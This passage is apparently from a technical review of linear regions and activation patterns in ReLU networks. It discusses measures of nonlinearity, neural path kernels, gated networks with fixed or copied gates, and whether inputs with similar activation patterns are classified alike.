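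They also compared pairs of networks on the same loops. A network trained on random labels should need a more nonlinear function than one trained on correct labels, and data augmentation should make the function smoother. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 loops on which each measure was higher for the network that should be more nonlinear.

| More nonlinear network, compared with | VGG8: deviation | VGG8: regions | ResNet18: deviation | ResNet18: regions |
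|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random labels, correct labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 60% random labels, correct labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| 100% random labels, correct labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No augmentation, augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| Trained, untrained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

In VGG8, random labels increased the deviation on essentially every loop but the number of regions on almost none. In ResNet18, they usually increased both. Augmentation reduced the deviation in ResNet18 but increased the number of regions on nearly every loop. The number of regions fails as a measure of nonlinearity here because the same change in training moves it in opposite directions in different architectures. It did usually differ between trained and untrained networks.

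The perfect record for deviation is partly due to how the networks were trained. Networks with random labels were trained until they classified every training image correctly, while those with correct labels stopped once their training loss fell below a threshold. Longer training can enlarge the scores, which would by itself raise the deviation. Comparisons among the networks with random labels avoid this problem. In those comparisons, deviation correctly put the 80% and 100% networks at the top, but it could not separate 40% from 60% in VGG8, or 60% from 80% in ResNet18.

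The last experiment varied the width of ResNet18 from 1 to 64, with 20% of the training labels random. Test error showed double descent, with its peak at width 16. The deviation was low in the narrow networks, also peaked at width 16, and declined in the wider ones. The number of regions kept growing with width, so beyond width 16, wider networks crossed more regions while staying closer to a straight line.

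### How similar neighbouring maps are

The KTH researchers conclude that neighbouring regions become more alike as networks widen past the peak. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the deviation alone. The 512 small teeth have slopes of about 1 and −1, so neighbouring maps differ half as much as in the single large tooth, although the deviation is a thousand times smaller. The later study by Gamba and colleagues supports the conclusion further, because in similar experiments the slopes shrank past the peak, and when all slopes are small, so are the differences between them.

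Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the slopes of neighbouring regions more directly. In networks with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs trained on MNIST, they found that a region's slope was closely related to those of the regions around it. Batch normalisation weakened the relation slightly.

They also found that networks with similar test accuracy (97.5% to 98.3%) can have very different regions. For each region, they calculated the largest ball that fits inside it and within the allowed range of pixel values. Batch normalisation produced the narrowest regions, while dropout, which turns off random units during training, narrowed mainly those on the decision boundaries.

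More evidence comes from test images whose regions contain no training images. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, trained networks with three layers of 32 units on photographs of house numbers. On average, only 175 of the 26,032 test images shared a region with any of the 73,257 training images. Over 99% of the test images therefore had an activation pattern that no training image had, yet the trained network classified 72% of the test set correctly. The maps in regions without training images must agree with those at the training images well enough to give the right class most of the time.

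In *TropEx* (2021), Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu extracted the affine maps that a network uses on its training data and studied their coefficients instead of counting regions. A compressed network built only from the regions that contain training data recovered some but not all of the original's performance, so the other regions aren't entirely redundant. They also found that convolutional and fully connected networks differ considerably in how they use their regions to generalise.

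Another way to find out how much regions matter is to remove some of them. Plate and colleagues did this in 2026 by shifting biases and merging units, adjusting the next layer's biases after each change to cancel the average error. In a small random network with two hidden layers, this reduced the number of regions from 107 to 44, and the new outputs still explained 99.8% of the variance in the old ones.

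They also trained networks with five layers of 25 units to reproduce a standard test function with several peaks and valleys, and compared three ways of shrinking them. Pruning removes the units with the smallest weights and briefly retrains the network. A student is a smaller network trained from scratch to imitate the original. The last column shows the time a solver needed to find the function's minimum using the network.

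| Network | Regions | R² on test data | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | 147 s |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.9875 | 49 s |
| Pruned | 5,154 | 0.8642 | 32 s |
| Student | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 21 s |
| Original, trained with a penalty on large weights | 8,560 | 0.9998 | 10 s |

The student has 36% fewer regions than the original and is almost as accurate. The pruned network has more regions than the student and is much less accurate. At least a third of the original's regions were therefore unnecessary for this function, though it matters which ones are removed. Plate and colleagues argue that the number of regions strongly affects solving time, and the first four rows fit this. The network in the last row does not, because it has the most regions and the shortest solving time. The penalty also tends to keep gates stable and tighten the limits on pre-activations,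 both of which help the solver.

These findings are a reason not to use the Hamming distance in the similarity test, which measures whether closeness between patterns predicts closeness between maps. Two inputs can differ in thousands of gates because thousands of nearly redundant boundaries lie between them, and the number of boundaries grows with the size of the network even when the function gets smoother. A large Hamming distance is therefore weak evidence that two maps differ.

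Neighbouring regions are close together in both activation pattern and input space, so the similarity of their maps doesn't show which distance is the better guide. None of these studies ran the full similarity test, which would compare the two distances on the same pairs of inputs. The KTH researchers suggest counting regions in a way that gives redundant ones less weight, but leave this to future work.

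### What a region count can show

The maximum region count is still useful for comparing what architectures could compute. The folding network proves that some functions need 1,023 units in one layer but only 20 units spread over ten layers, and this result doesn't depend on measurements of typical or trained networks. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also uses the maximum to measure expressivity. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* accepts this use and objects only to treating the count as a measure of a trained network's complexity.

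The average number of regions in random networks is harder to interpret. Joyce and Verschelde counted every region in small untrained networks, with and without skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. With six layers of five units, the average was 207 regions with skip connections and 118 without. Skip connections raised the average in all six designs they tested, and they conclude that these connections make a network inherently more expressive. But they also point out that the upper bound on the number of regions is the same for both kinds of network, and the averages don't measure how different the linear maps on the extra regions are.

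A very low region count is more informative than a high one, because a network with few regions cannot bend in many places. Muthivhi and van Zyl used this to detect collapse, a failure of self-supervised training in which the encoder gives nearly the same features for every image. They caused collapse by removing a part of SimSiam that normally prevents it. After about 150 training steps, only around 5% of the initial regions on their test plane remained. The spread of the features, whose shrinking is the usual warning sign, began to shrink only around step 400.

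They attribute the loss of regions to the training objective. SimSiam pulls together the features of two versions of the same image, which encourages the versions to share activation patterns, but it never pushes the features of different images apart. Methods that do, such as SimCLR, added regions faster during training.

When training did not collapse, networks with similar numbers of regions could still differ considerably in accuracy. On MNIST, BYOL, another method that only pulls versions of the same image together, ended with 3,730 regions, about as many as SimSiam, but its accuracy was 11 percentage points lower.

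## Training with the gates held fixed

In a ReLU network, a unit's weights determine both which inputs turn it on and what value it outputs when on. Ordinary training changes both together, so we can't tell from the trained network which change made it accurate. Several researchers have therefore built networks in which one set of weights controls the gates, which turn units on or off, and another determines what the units output when on. They can then hold the gates fixed, train the other weights, and measure how much accuracy the network loses.

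### Path features and path values

The theory behind these experiments starts from the paths that run from an input coordinate, through one unit in each hidden layer, to an output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, assign two numbers to each path p:

- the path feature φₚ(x), which is the value of the input coordinate where the path begins, multiplied by all the gates along the path;
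- the path value vₚ, which is the product of all the weights along the path.

If any gate on the path is off, the path feature is zero. If they are all on, it equals the input coordinate. Multiplying out the matrices of the effective map then gives the output as an inner product:

f(x) = Σₚ φₚ(x) vₚ.

A bias counts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The two-gate network f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has five paths with non-zero values.

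| Path | Path value | Path feature at (3, 1) | Path feature at (0.7, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, first unit | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| x₂, first unit | −2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x₁, second unit | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| x₂, second unit | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| constant 1, second unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At (3, 1) the sum is 6 − 2 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 1, and at (0.7, 0.25) it is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, as before.

The input and the gates appear only in the path features, and the weights only in the path values. In an ordinary network this separation is purely formal, because the gates also depend on the weights. The path values also cannot vary independently. A network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units has about 210 billion paths to each output, but only about 150,000 weights.

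### Similarity as a count of shared paths

The neural path kernel measures how similar two inputs are by the inner product of their path features:

K(x, x′) = Σₚ φₚ(x) φₚ(x′).

A path contributes to this sum only if all its gates are on for both inputs. In a fully connected network, the same number of these shared active paths begins at every input coordinate. If N(x, x′) is that number, the sum becomes

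K(x, x′) = (x · x′) · N(x, x′).

A path can go from any unit in one layer to any unit in the next, so N is the product, across hidden layers, of the number of units in each layer that are on for both inputs.

Suppose a network has two hidden layers of three units, and consider the inputs A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1). A turns on units 1 and 2 of the first layer and units 1 and 3 of the second, while B turns on units 2 and 3 of the first layer and all three units of the second. One first-layer unit and two second-layer units are on for both inputs, so N = 1 · 2 = 2. Since A · B = 5, the kernel is 2 · 5 = 10. Summing over the shared paths gives the same result, because the two from the first coordinate contribute 1 · 3 each and the two from the second contribute 2 · 1 each.

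The kernel still depends directly on the inputs. If x · x′ = 0, the kernel is zero however many paths the inputs share. Even if two inputs have identical activation patterns, the kernel depends on their lengths and the angle between them.

The number of active paths two inputs share also depends on which layers their differing gates are in, while Hamming distance only counts those gates. Suppose a network has five hidden layers of 100 units, and each input turns on 50 units per layer. Two inputs that differ in 20 gates in every layer share 40 active units per layer, so (40/50)⁵, or 33%, of the paths active for one are also active for the other. If they instead differ in all 100 gates of one layer and agree everywhere else, the Hamming distance is still 100, but they share no active paths. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units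 Using Duality*, point out that an inner product of two lists of gates would add the layers' counts of shared active units instead of multiplying them.

The path kernel also describes how very wide networks learn. The neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for studying training, compares the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at two inputs. It indicates how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. Suppose the gates are fixed, and every weight starts at +σ or −σ with equal probability, independently of the gates. If a path has d weights, the derivative of its value with respect to any one of them has size σ^(d−1). Each path that is active for both inputs therefore adds d · σ^(2(d−1)) times the product of its two starting values to the tangent kernel. Pairs of different paths add terms with random signs, which average to zero. Lakshminarayanan and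 Singh prove that, as the layers get wider, the tangent kernel approaches

d · σ^(2(d−1)) · K(x, x′).

In this limit, a network with fixed gates extends the training labels to new inputs according to the similarity K. Practical networks are narrower and their gates change during training, so we can't infer from the theorem how much the gates matter in them.

### Separating the gates from the weights

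Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested this with a deep gated network, which consists of two networks of the same shape. The gate network is a ReLU network that receives the image and determines which units are on. The value network also receives the image and produces the prediction. Each of its units computes a weighted sum with its own weights and multiplies the result by the gate of the matching unit in the gate network.

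They compared four set-ups:

- The gate network has random weights and never trains. The value network starts from other random weights and trains.
- The gate network has random weights and never trains. The value network starts from the same random weights, as in an ordinary ReLU network.
- The gate network is a copy of a trained ReLU network and trains no further. The value network starts from new random weights and trains.
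- Both networks start from random weights and train together.

The last set-up requires soft gates because a hard gate's derivative is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient descent can't adjust the gate. The soft gate is 1/(1 + e^(−4q)), where q is the pre-activation in the gate network.

"Fixed gates" here means that the weights of the gate network are fixed. Every image still gets its own activation pattern.

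The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The fully connected network has four hidden layers of 128 units, and the convolutional network has four convolutional layers. The pooled version also averages each channel over the whole image before the final layers. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are optimisers. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the copied gates' improvement over random gates as a share of the ordinary network's improvement over random gates.

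| Network, data set, optimiser | Random gates | Both trained together | Copied gates | Ordinary network | Lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
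| Pooled, CIFAR-10, SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
| Pooled, CIFAR-10, Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

With random gates, starting the value network from the gate network's weights rather than from others made almost no difference to accuracy. The pooled network trained with Adam reached 67.1% either way. With copied gates it reached 79.7%, close to the ordinary network's 80.3%, even though the value network learned all its weights from scratch.

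Copying the gates worked less well for the convolutional network without pooling. With SGD, copied gates gave 63.1%, against 67.0% for the ordinary network, so they recovered only about half of the ordinary network's lead.

The gates also improved gradually. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the pooled network for 60 epochs, copied its gates every ten epochs, and trained a new value network on each copy. Accuracy was 72% with the gates from epoch 10 and rose with every later copy, reaching 79.4% at epoch 60. In a separate test on 200 images of the digits 4 and 7, the path kernel fitted the labels increasingly well as training went on.

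### How much of the information is in the gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is in its gates. The experiments support the narrower claim that once a network has good gates, it often doesn't need the particular weights it learned with them.

The new value network is trained on all the labels again, so its accuracy depends on what it learns from them as well as on the copied gates. None of the four set-ups does the reverse, keeping a trained value network and relearning the gates. Finding the gate pattern for a new photograph also requires running the complete trained gate network, with all its weights. The experiment therefore still uses the trained weights to set the gates and discards only their use in multiplication.

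The pooled network also did surprisingly well with random, untrained gates, reaching 67.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Training the value weights alone therefore provides 57 of the 70 percentage points by which the ordinary network beats guessing.

A wider network might need trained gates even less. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite a result of 77.4% that Arora and colleagues calculated for an infinitely wide convolutional network with pooling. Gates hardly change during training in that limit, so they stay essentially random. The comparison isn't exact, because Arora and colleagues' finite network reached 83.3%, better than the one in these experiments. But it suggests that a large part of the 13-point gap between random and trained gates comes from having too few random gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh emphasize the rest of the gap, noting that finite networks beat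 the infinite one only when their gates were trained.

### The case for random gates

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, had started from nearly the opposite hypothesis. Their gated linear unit has one weight vector u for the gate and another, w, for the multiplication:

g(x) = 1[u · x ≥ 0] · (w · x),

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The gate vectors are random and stay fixed. They argue that gradient descent is only important for learning w, because random gates already make the network expressive enough.

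Fixing the gates makes a network much easier to analyse. A network with one hidden layer of k units becomes a linear function of k copies of the input, each multiplied by a gate, so finding the best weights is a convex problem if the loss is convex. Fiat and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, about m/d units are enough to memorise m random examples with d coordinates each. The best comparable theorem for ReLU networks at the time required about m²/d units.

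In the experiments, ReLU networks and networks with fixed gates both needed about m/d units to memorise random data. With fewer units, training the gates as well helped no more than doubling the number of units would have. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ReLU networks did slightly better at every width. Both kinds of network failed completely to learn the parity of 100 bits.

Their analysis also shows why random gates can't improve on the input as a measure of similarity. If the angle between two inputs is θ (in radians), a random gate is on for both with probability

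1/2 − θ/(2π).

A random gate is active for both of two inputs with probability 1/2 if they point in the same direction, 1/3 if they are 60 degrees apart, 1/4 if they are 90 degrees apart and 0 if they point in opposite directions. With many random gates in one hidden layer, pairs of inputs that share more active gates are therefore closer in angle. A linear predictor can still use the gates to fit nonlinear functions. But if activation patterns group photographs by content better than the angles between the photographs do, that improvement must come from training the gates.

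The two sets of results agree where they overlap. On MNIST with SGD, Lakshminarayanan and Singh found an error rate of 4.15% with random gates and 2.15% with an ordinary network. The gap is only two percentage points, but the ordinary network made about half as many errors. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 8 to 13 points. The hypothesis that gates need no training therefore fits the simple images in MNIST fairly well but the photographs in CIFAR-10 badly. Fiat and colleagues studied only networks with one hidden layer, and they acknowledge that using the same weights to set the gates and compute the output can guide training in a better direction.

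### Giving the value network only the gates

In the experiments so far, the value network received both the image and the gates. Comparing gates with inputs directly requires withholding the image from the value network. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, did this by giving the value network a list of ones instead. The gate network still received the image.

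Each path feature is then 1 if the path is active and 0 otherwise. The factor x · x′ drops out of the kernel, leaving only the number of shared active paths times the number of input coordinates. The output depends on the image only through the activation pattern, so two images with the same pattern get the same scores. For example, a value network with two gates could produce at most four different outputs.

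The table gives test accuracies for networks with copied gates. VGG-16 and ResNet-110 are deep image classifiers with 16 and 110 layers.

| Network | Ordinary network | Value network gets image and gates | Value network gets gates only | Gates only, layers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
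| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

Removing the image from the value network lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. It also made little difference when the two networks trained together from random weights. The four-layer convolutional network then scored 77.2% with the image and 77.7% without it, and VGG-16 scored 93.0% either way.

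This is the best evidence so far that patterns pass the prediction test, which compares how easily a fixed family of predictors can use each description. With all its gates on, a value network that takes the image as input is a linear function of the pixels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained a linear version of VGG-16, with average pooling and no ReLUs, and it reached only 37.8% on CIFAR-10. The pattern is therefore far more useful than the pixels to a network that can't create its own gates.

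The pattern has far more bits than the image, so the result doesn't show that the pattern is a compact summary of it. In the usual layout for images of this size, the convolutional layers of VGG-16 have about 276,000 ReLUs, each contributing one bit to the pattern, while a CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits (3,072 eight-bit numbers). The pattern could therefore record almost everything in the image. Repeating the test with random gates would help separate the effect of training the gates from the effect of having so many.

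### Shuffling the layers

In the last column of the table, each image keeps its own gates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues changed only which layer of the value network uses which layer's gates. For instance, the gates from the first layer of the gate network might control the third layer of the value network. They trained a new value network for each order of the gate layers and kept that order in testing. For the networks with four hidden layers, they tried all 23 other orders and averaged the results. In VGG-16 and ResNet-110, whose layers differ in size, they reversed the order within each block of equally wide layers.

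The path kernel predicts that shuffling will do no harm, at least in wide, fully connected networks. The number of shared active paths is a product over layers, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. In the small example above, N would be 2 · 1 instead of 1 · 2.

So the value network needs the gates' on/off states, but not in their original order. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that a network builds complicated features from simple ones, layer by layer, because a value network with a constant input and shuffled gates has no image to build them from. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that to interpret a deep gated network, one should ignore the value network and study the gates. But the gate network is itself an ordinary ReLU network with layers in their usual order, so it may still build features layer by layer. Exchanging patterns between images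 would be a much harsher test, because with a constant input it would leave the value network with no information about the image it has to classify.

### Simpler gates and single paths

A deep linearly gated network simplifies the gate network by removing its ReLUs, so every gate switches along a single flat boundary through the whole input space instead of a bent one. With average pooling and a constant input to the value network, the VGG-16 version reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.6% and 73.4% for ordinary VGG-16. Restoring max pooling raised accuracy to 92.1% and 69.1%, so most of the loss came from the change in pooling, not from removing the ReLUs.

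In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) found an even smaller loss in a simple five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 96.3% | 72.2% |
| Linear gates, image to value network | 85.3% | 73.2% |
| Linear gates, constant input to value network | 84.9% | 72.2% |
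| Linear network without gates | 42.3% | 40.8% |

The versions with linear gates fitted the training images less closely but did just as well on new ones. With the larger ResNet architecture, they did slightly worse than ReLU networks.

Lorik and colleagues describe the network as a mixture of experts, a model that combines many simple predictors, each used for some of the inputs. Each path is an expert, and its gates determine which inputs it applies to. On those inputs, its prediction is linear in the input, or constant if the value network gets a constant input.

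They argue that single paths are better to study than complete activation patterns. An active path is a partial pattern, since it requires one gate in each layer to be on and leaves the others free. A network with four hidden layers of 16 units has 65,536 ways to choose one unit per layer, but 2⁶⁴ conceivable activation patterns. If its gates are linear, each path is active on an intersection of four half-spaces, which is convex. In *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues use networks with linear gates to construct decision trees.

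The argument is weaker for ordinary ReLU networks, where these sets can have complicated shapes. Lorik and colleagues give an example with one input in which the same path is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and again between 2.5 and 3.5. The region for a complete activation pattern is always convex, but the region for a partial pattern, though the pattern is simpler, may not be.

They also tracked how the gates adapted to a task in which the inputs lay on a circle and the target changed slowly on one half and rapidly on the other. During training, many more paths became active on the slow half than on the fast half, both with ReLUs and with linear gates. A network with fixed random gates needed more than 2,000 iterations to reach a low training loss, far more than the networks with trainable gates.

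### When the gates settle

If the gates settled early, one could fix them and train only the weights, which is an easier problem. Pérez-Corral and colleagues propose the regime change hypothesis, that activation patterns usually stabilise before the weights do. They prove that, for almost every choice of weights and almost every input, a small enough change to the weights leaves the input's pattern the same. But the theorem doesn't specify how small the change must be, so we can't use it to determine whether real training steps are small enough.

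After each batch of training examples, they therefore recorded the average size of the weight changes and the share of gates that had flipped on a small, fixed set of validation inputs. They smoothed the two curves, rescaled each to run from about 0 to 1, and calculated each curve's average height, which is low if the curve drops early.

Across 18 combinations of network and data set, the average height was 3.85 times as large for the weights as for the gates. The ratio varied a great deal:

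- from 0.71 to 1.23 for four fully connected networks;
- from 1.12 to 3.6 for seven runs with convolutional networks;
- from 1.7 to 12 for seven transformers, in which they replaced the smooth units of the feed-forward layers with ReLUs where necessary.

The median was about 2.7. The gates settled later only in a fully connected network on MNIST, where many fluctuated during the first batches.

The optimiser may explain part of this difference. Adam and its variant AdamW divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so the weights can keep moving at about the same speed even when the gradients become small. None of the runs lowered the learning rate over time. GPT-2 had the highest ratio, and its weight curve hardly dropped, with an average height of 0.97. The average ratio was 1.8 in the six runs with SGD and 4.9 in the twelve with Adam or AdamW. However, the second group includes all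 the transformers, so the architecture could also be responsible.

Because each curve has its own scale, the ratio doesn't show when the gates stop changing. Infrequent flips can also add up over thousands of batches. In the experiment with copied gates, freezing them at epoch 10 instead of epoch 60 would have lowered accuracy by more than seven percentage points.

Gates can even keep switching while the function converges. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study a network with two ReLUs,

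f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + g,

which has to give a positive output at −1 and 1 and a negative output at 0. At x = 0 both pre-activations equal b, so both gates are on when b is positive and off otherwise. For a range of starting points and learning rates, they prove that training succeeds. After t steps, |w| is about 2 log t plus a constant, and b approaches zero. On the way, b fluctuates around zero, so the two gates at the middle point keep changing state while w moves more and more slowly.

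The example has only three data points and uses large learning rates, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but it does show that many gate changes can be harmless. When both gates are on at x = 0, the two units together add only 2b to the output there, which is almost nothing once b is close to zero. The measure of gate changes in the regime change experiments would count each of these flips in full.

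## Whether inputs with similar patterns are treated alike

The value networks that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained could classify photographs from the gates alone, but each had a great many weights to learn what the gates mean. A stricter version of the prediction test uses only the distances between patterns. If images whose patterns differ in few gates usually belong to the same class, we can classify a new image by finding the stored images with the most similar patterns.

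### Looking up the nearest pattern

Srivastava and colleagues tested this in 2014, using only the gates of the last hidden layer. They first plotted the patterns of the 10,000 MNIST test images with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The patterns formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Some images lay in the wrong cluster, such as 4s among the 9s, and the network had misclassified them.

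Before training, the patterns of this layer showed no structure, though those of the first hidden layer showed some. We would expect some structure in the first layer from Fiat and colleagues' analysis, because random first-layer gates reflect the angle between two inputs, and that angle tends to be smaller for two drawings of the same digit than for drawings of different digits.

They then classified test images by k nearest neighbours, which finds the k stored examples closest to a new one and assigns it the most common class among them. The table gives error rates. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so its gate records which sum was largest, as in max pooling.

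| Data set and network | Network's own error | Neighbours by activation values | Neighbours by pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.61% | – | 1.58% |
| MNIST, maxout | 1.16% | 1.21% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10, maxout | 9.94% | 9.63% | 11.36% |
| CIFAR-100, maxout | 34.49% | 37.54% | 43.63% |

Keeping only the gates and discarding the activation values barely reduces accuracy on MNIST, but reduces it by about six percentage points on CIFAR-100. The loss was also large on ImageNet. With five guesses allowed per image, error rose from 19.2% to 29.2% for one network and from 13.5% to 20.4% for a better one. The patterns are very compact, however. At 4,096 gates per image, the patterns for the whole training set of over a million images fit into about half a gigabyte.

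### Unique patterns that still reveal the class

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, used the gates of all layers together. They first measured how often images share a pattern. If n images fall into m activation regions, the redundancy ratio is

(n − m) / n.

In Lee and colleagues' MNIST network, 10,000 test images fell into 9,986 regions, so the ratio is 0.0014. The ratio was also near zero in almost all the networks that He and colleagues trained, so nearly every training image had a region to itself.

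Simple algorithms could still recover the classes from these patterns. K-means sorted the patterns into ten clusters without using labels, and the researchers then gave each cluster the label that fitted it best. The table shows the accuracy for convolutional networks trained on MNIST.

| Method | VGG-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNeXt-26 | DenseNet-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 99.95% | 98.96% | 99.66% | 98.31% | 69.87% |
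| Nearest neighbours | 99.33% | 99.32% | 99.49% | 99.24% | 98.59% |

DenseNet-28 does much worse with K-means, probably because K-means needs each class to form one compact cluster. Nearest neighbours can succeed whenever the few closest patterns have the right label.

The results for fully connected networks were weaker. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of up to 100 units, K-means reached about 70% accuracy, while nearest neighbours and logistic regression (a linear classifier) both exceeded 90%. On CIFAR-10, with five hidden layers, nearest neighbours and logistic regression reached about 50%, roughly the accuracy of the networks themselves.

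Neither Srivastava and colleagues nor He and colleagues ran the same algorithms on raw pixels, so their results lack the comparison that the prediction test requires. As a rough guide, nearest neighbours on raw pixels usually classify about 97% of MNIST digits correctly, but less than 40% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The maxout patterns reach 88.6% on CIFAR-10, so they are almost certainly much better than pixels for this purpose. For the small fully connected networks on MNIST, an accuracy above 90% may be no improvement over pixels.

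Patterns can be unique to each image and still reveal its class. Suppose a network has 1,000 gates, of which 900 depend on details such as stroke thickness and are each on or off at random for every image. The other 100 depend only on the class, and half of them differ between any two classes. Two images of the same class then differ in 450 gates on average, and two images of different classes in 500.

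The chance that two images of one class share a complete pattern is 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, so every image has its own. But the number of gates on which two patterns differ has a standard deviation of only about 15, so with thousands of stored images, the closest patterns almost always belong to the right class. If we compare only the 100 class-dependent gates, the average distance becomes 0 within a class and 50 between classes. The classes are then easier to tell apart, but all images in a class have the same description.

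Real networks behave somewhat like this. He et al. compared the layers of a network with five hidden layers of 40 units, trained on CIFAR-10. Almost every image had a unique activation pattern in the first layer, but those patterns alone were poor for recovering the images' classes. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and the classes became easier to recover. The last layer's patterns alone recovered the classes about as well as the patterns of all five layers together.

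An untrained network gave almost every MNIST image its own pattern, so uniqueness is also not a sign that a network has learned anything. The distances between these patterns were only weakly related to class. Accuracy rose with network width, length of training and the number of training images.

He et al. report that over 80% of random points were redundant, and conclude that patterns stop being unique away from the data. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the random points were much closer to one another than the MNIST digits were. They came from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, whereas a typical digit, with pixel values from 0 to 1, is at a distance of about 9 from the origin. Points that close together would share patterns more often even if all regions were the same size.

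Training a network to make its codes as distinct as possible does not necessarily destroy class information. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained encoders without labels so that an image could be identified from its 128-bit code, even after noise flipped some of the bits. The training also made the code of one altered version of an image, such as a crop, predictable from another version.

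They then used each CIFAR-10 test image to search for similar training images by Hamming distance, counting those of the same class as relevant. The mean average precision, a measure of how high the relevant images rank, was 40.5%, compared with about 10% for random ranking. Codes from SimCLR reached 34.2%, and the best of three purpose-built hashing methods 29.0%. The bits are the signs of the encoder's final outputs, so this result applies to a short code and not the full activation pattern.

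### The polytope lens

A network's units are often hard to interpret one at a time. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers therefore often look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that directions are an incomplete description, because scaling up a layer's activations keeps their direction the same but can switch gates later in the network and so change what the network does with them.

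"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes describing networks by their activation regions, which it calls polytopes. Its version of the activation pattern, the spline code, lists the state of each gate from a chosen hidden layer onwards. The regions therefore divide the space of that layer's activations, not the space of images. The experiments compare patterns with hidden activations and directions, and do not test whether patterns describe a network's behaviour better than pixels do.

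The proposal relies on the similarity test. Black and colleagues argue that codes differing in few gates select similar maps on average, as long as no unit has unusually large weights. They say this could be checked by measuring the difference between the slopes, but they don't report doing so, and instead tested three predictions about meaning. The many nearly redundant boundaries in trained networks make the relation doubtful for large Hamming distances.

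The first was that small groups of neighbouring regions would each have a single meaning, even where a direction has several. They clustered the codes of words and word fragments in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. GPT-2 has smooth units, so the codes record only whether each pre-activation is positive. One cluster contained decimal points in numbers, another references to figures and tables, and a third expressions for spans of time. Clusters in early layers tended to contain similar strings, such as "http" and "https".

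The researchers judged the clusters by looking at examples, and clusters of the original activations also mostly had a single meaning. The experiment therefore shows that the gates alone preserve much of the meaning, but not that they work better than activations. The researchers also extracted a set of directions from the activations using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few recurring parts. These directions mostly had a single meaning too, in both GPT-2 Small and InceptionV1. This is evidence against the strongest version of the proposal, that even the best directions change meaning from region to region.

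The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes. Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the Euclidean distance between their hidden activations. They divided by this distance because images of different classes tend to have more distant activations, which would produce more gate changes even if the boundaries were spread evenly.

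In a trained InceptionV1, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it was larger in layers closer to the output. In an untrained network, the density was not lower within classes.

So a change of class affects the gates slightly more than it affects the distance between activations. But activations still gave lower error rates than patterns in Srivastava and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classification tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

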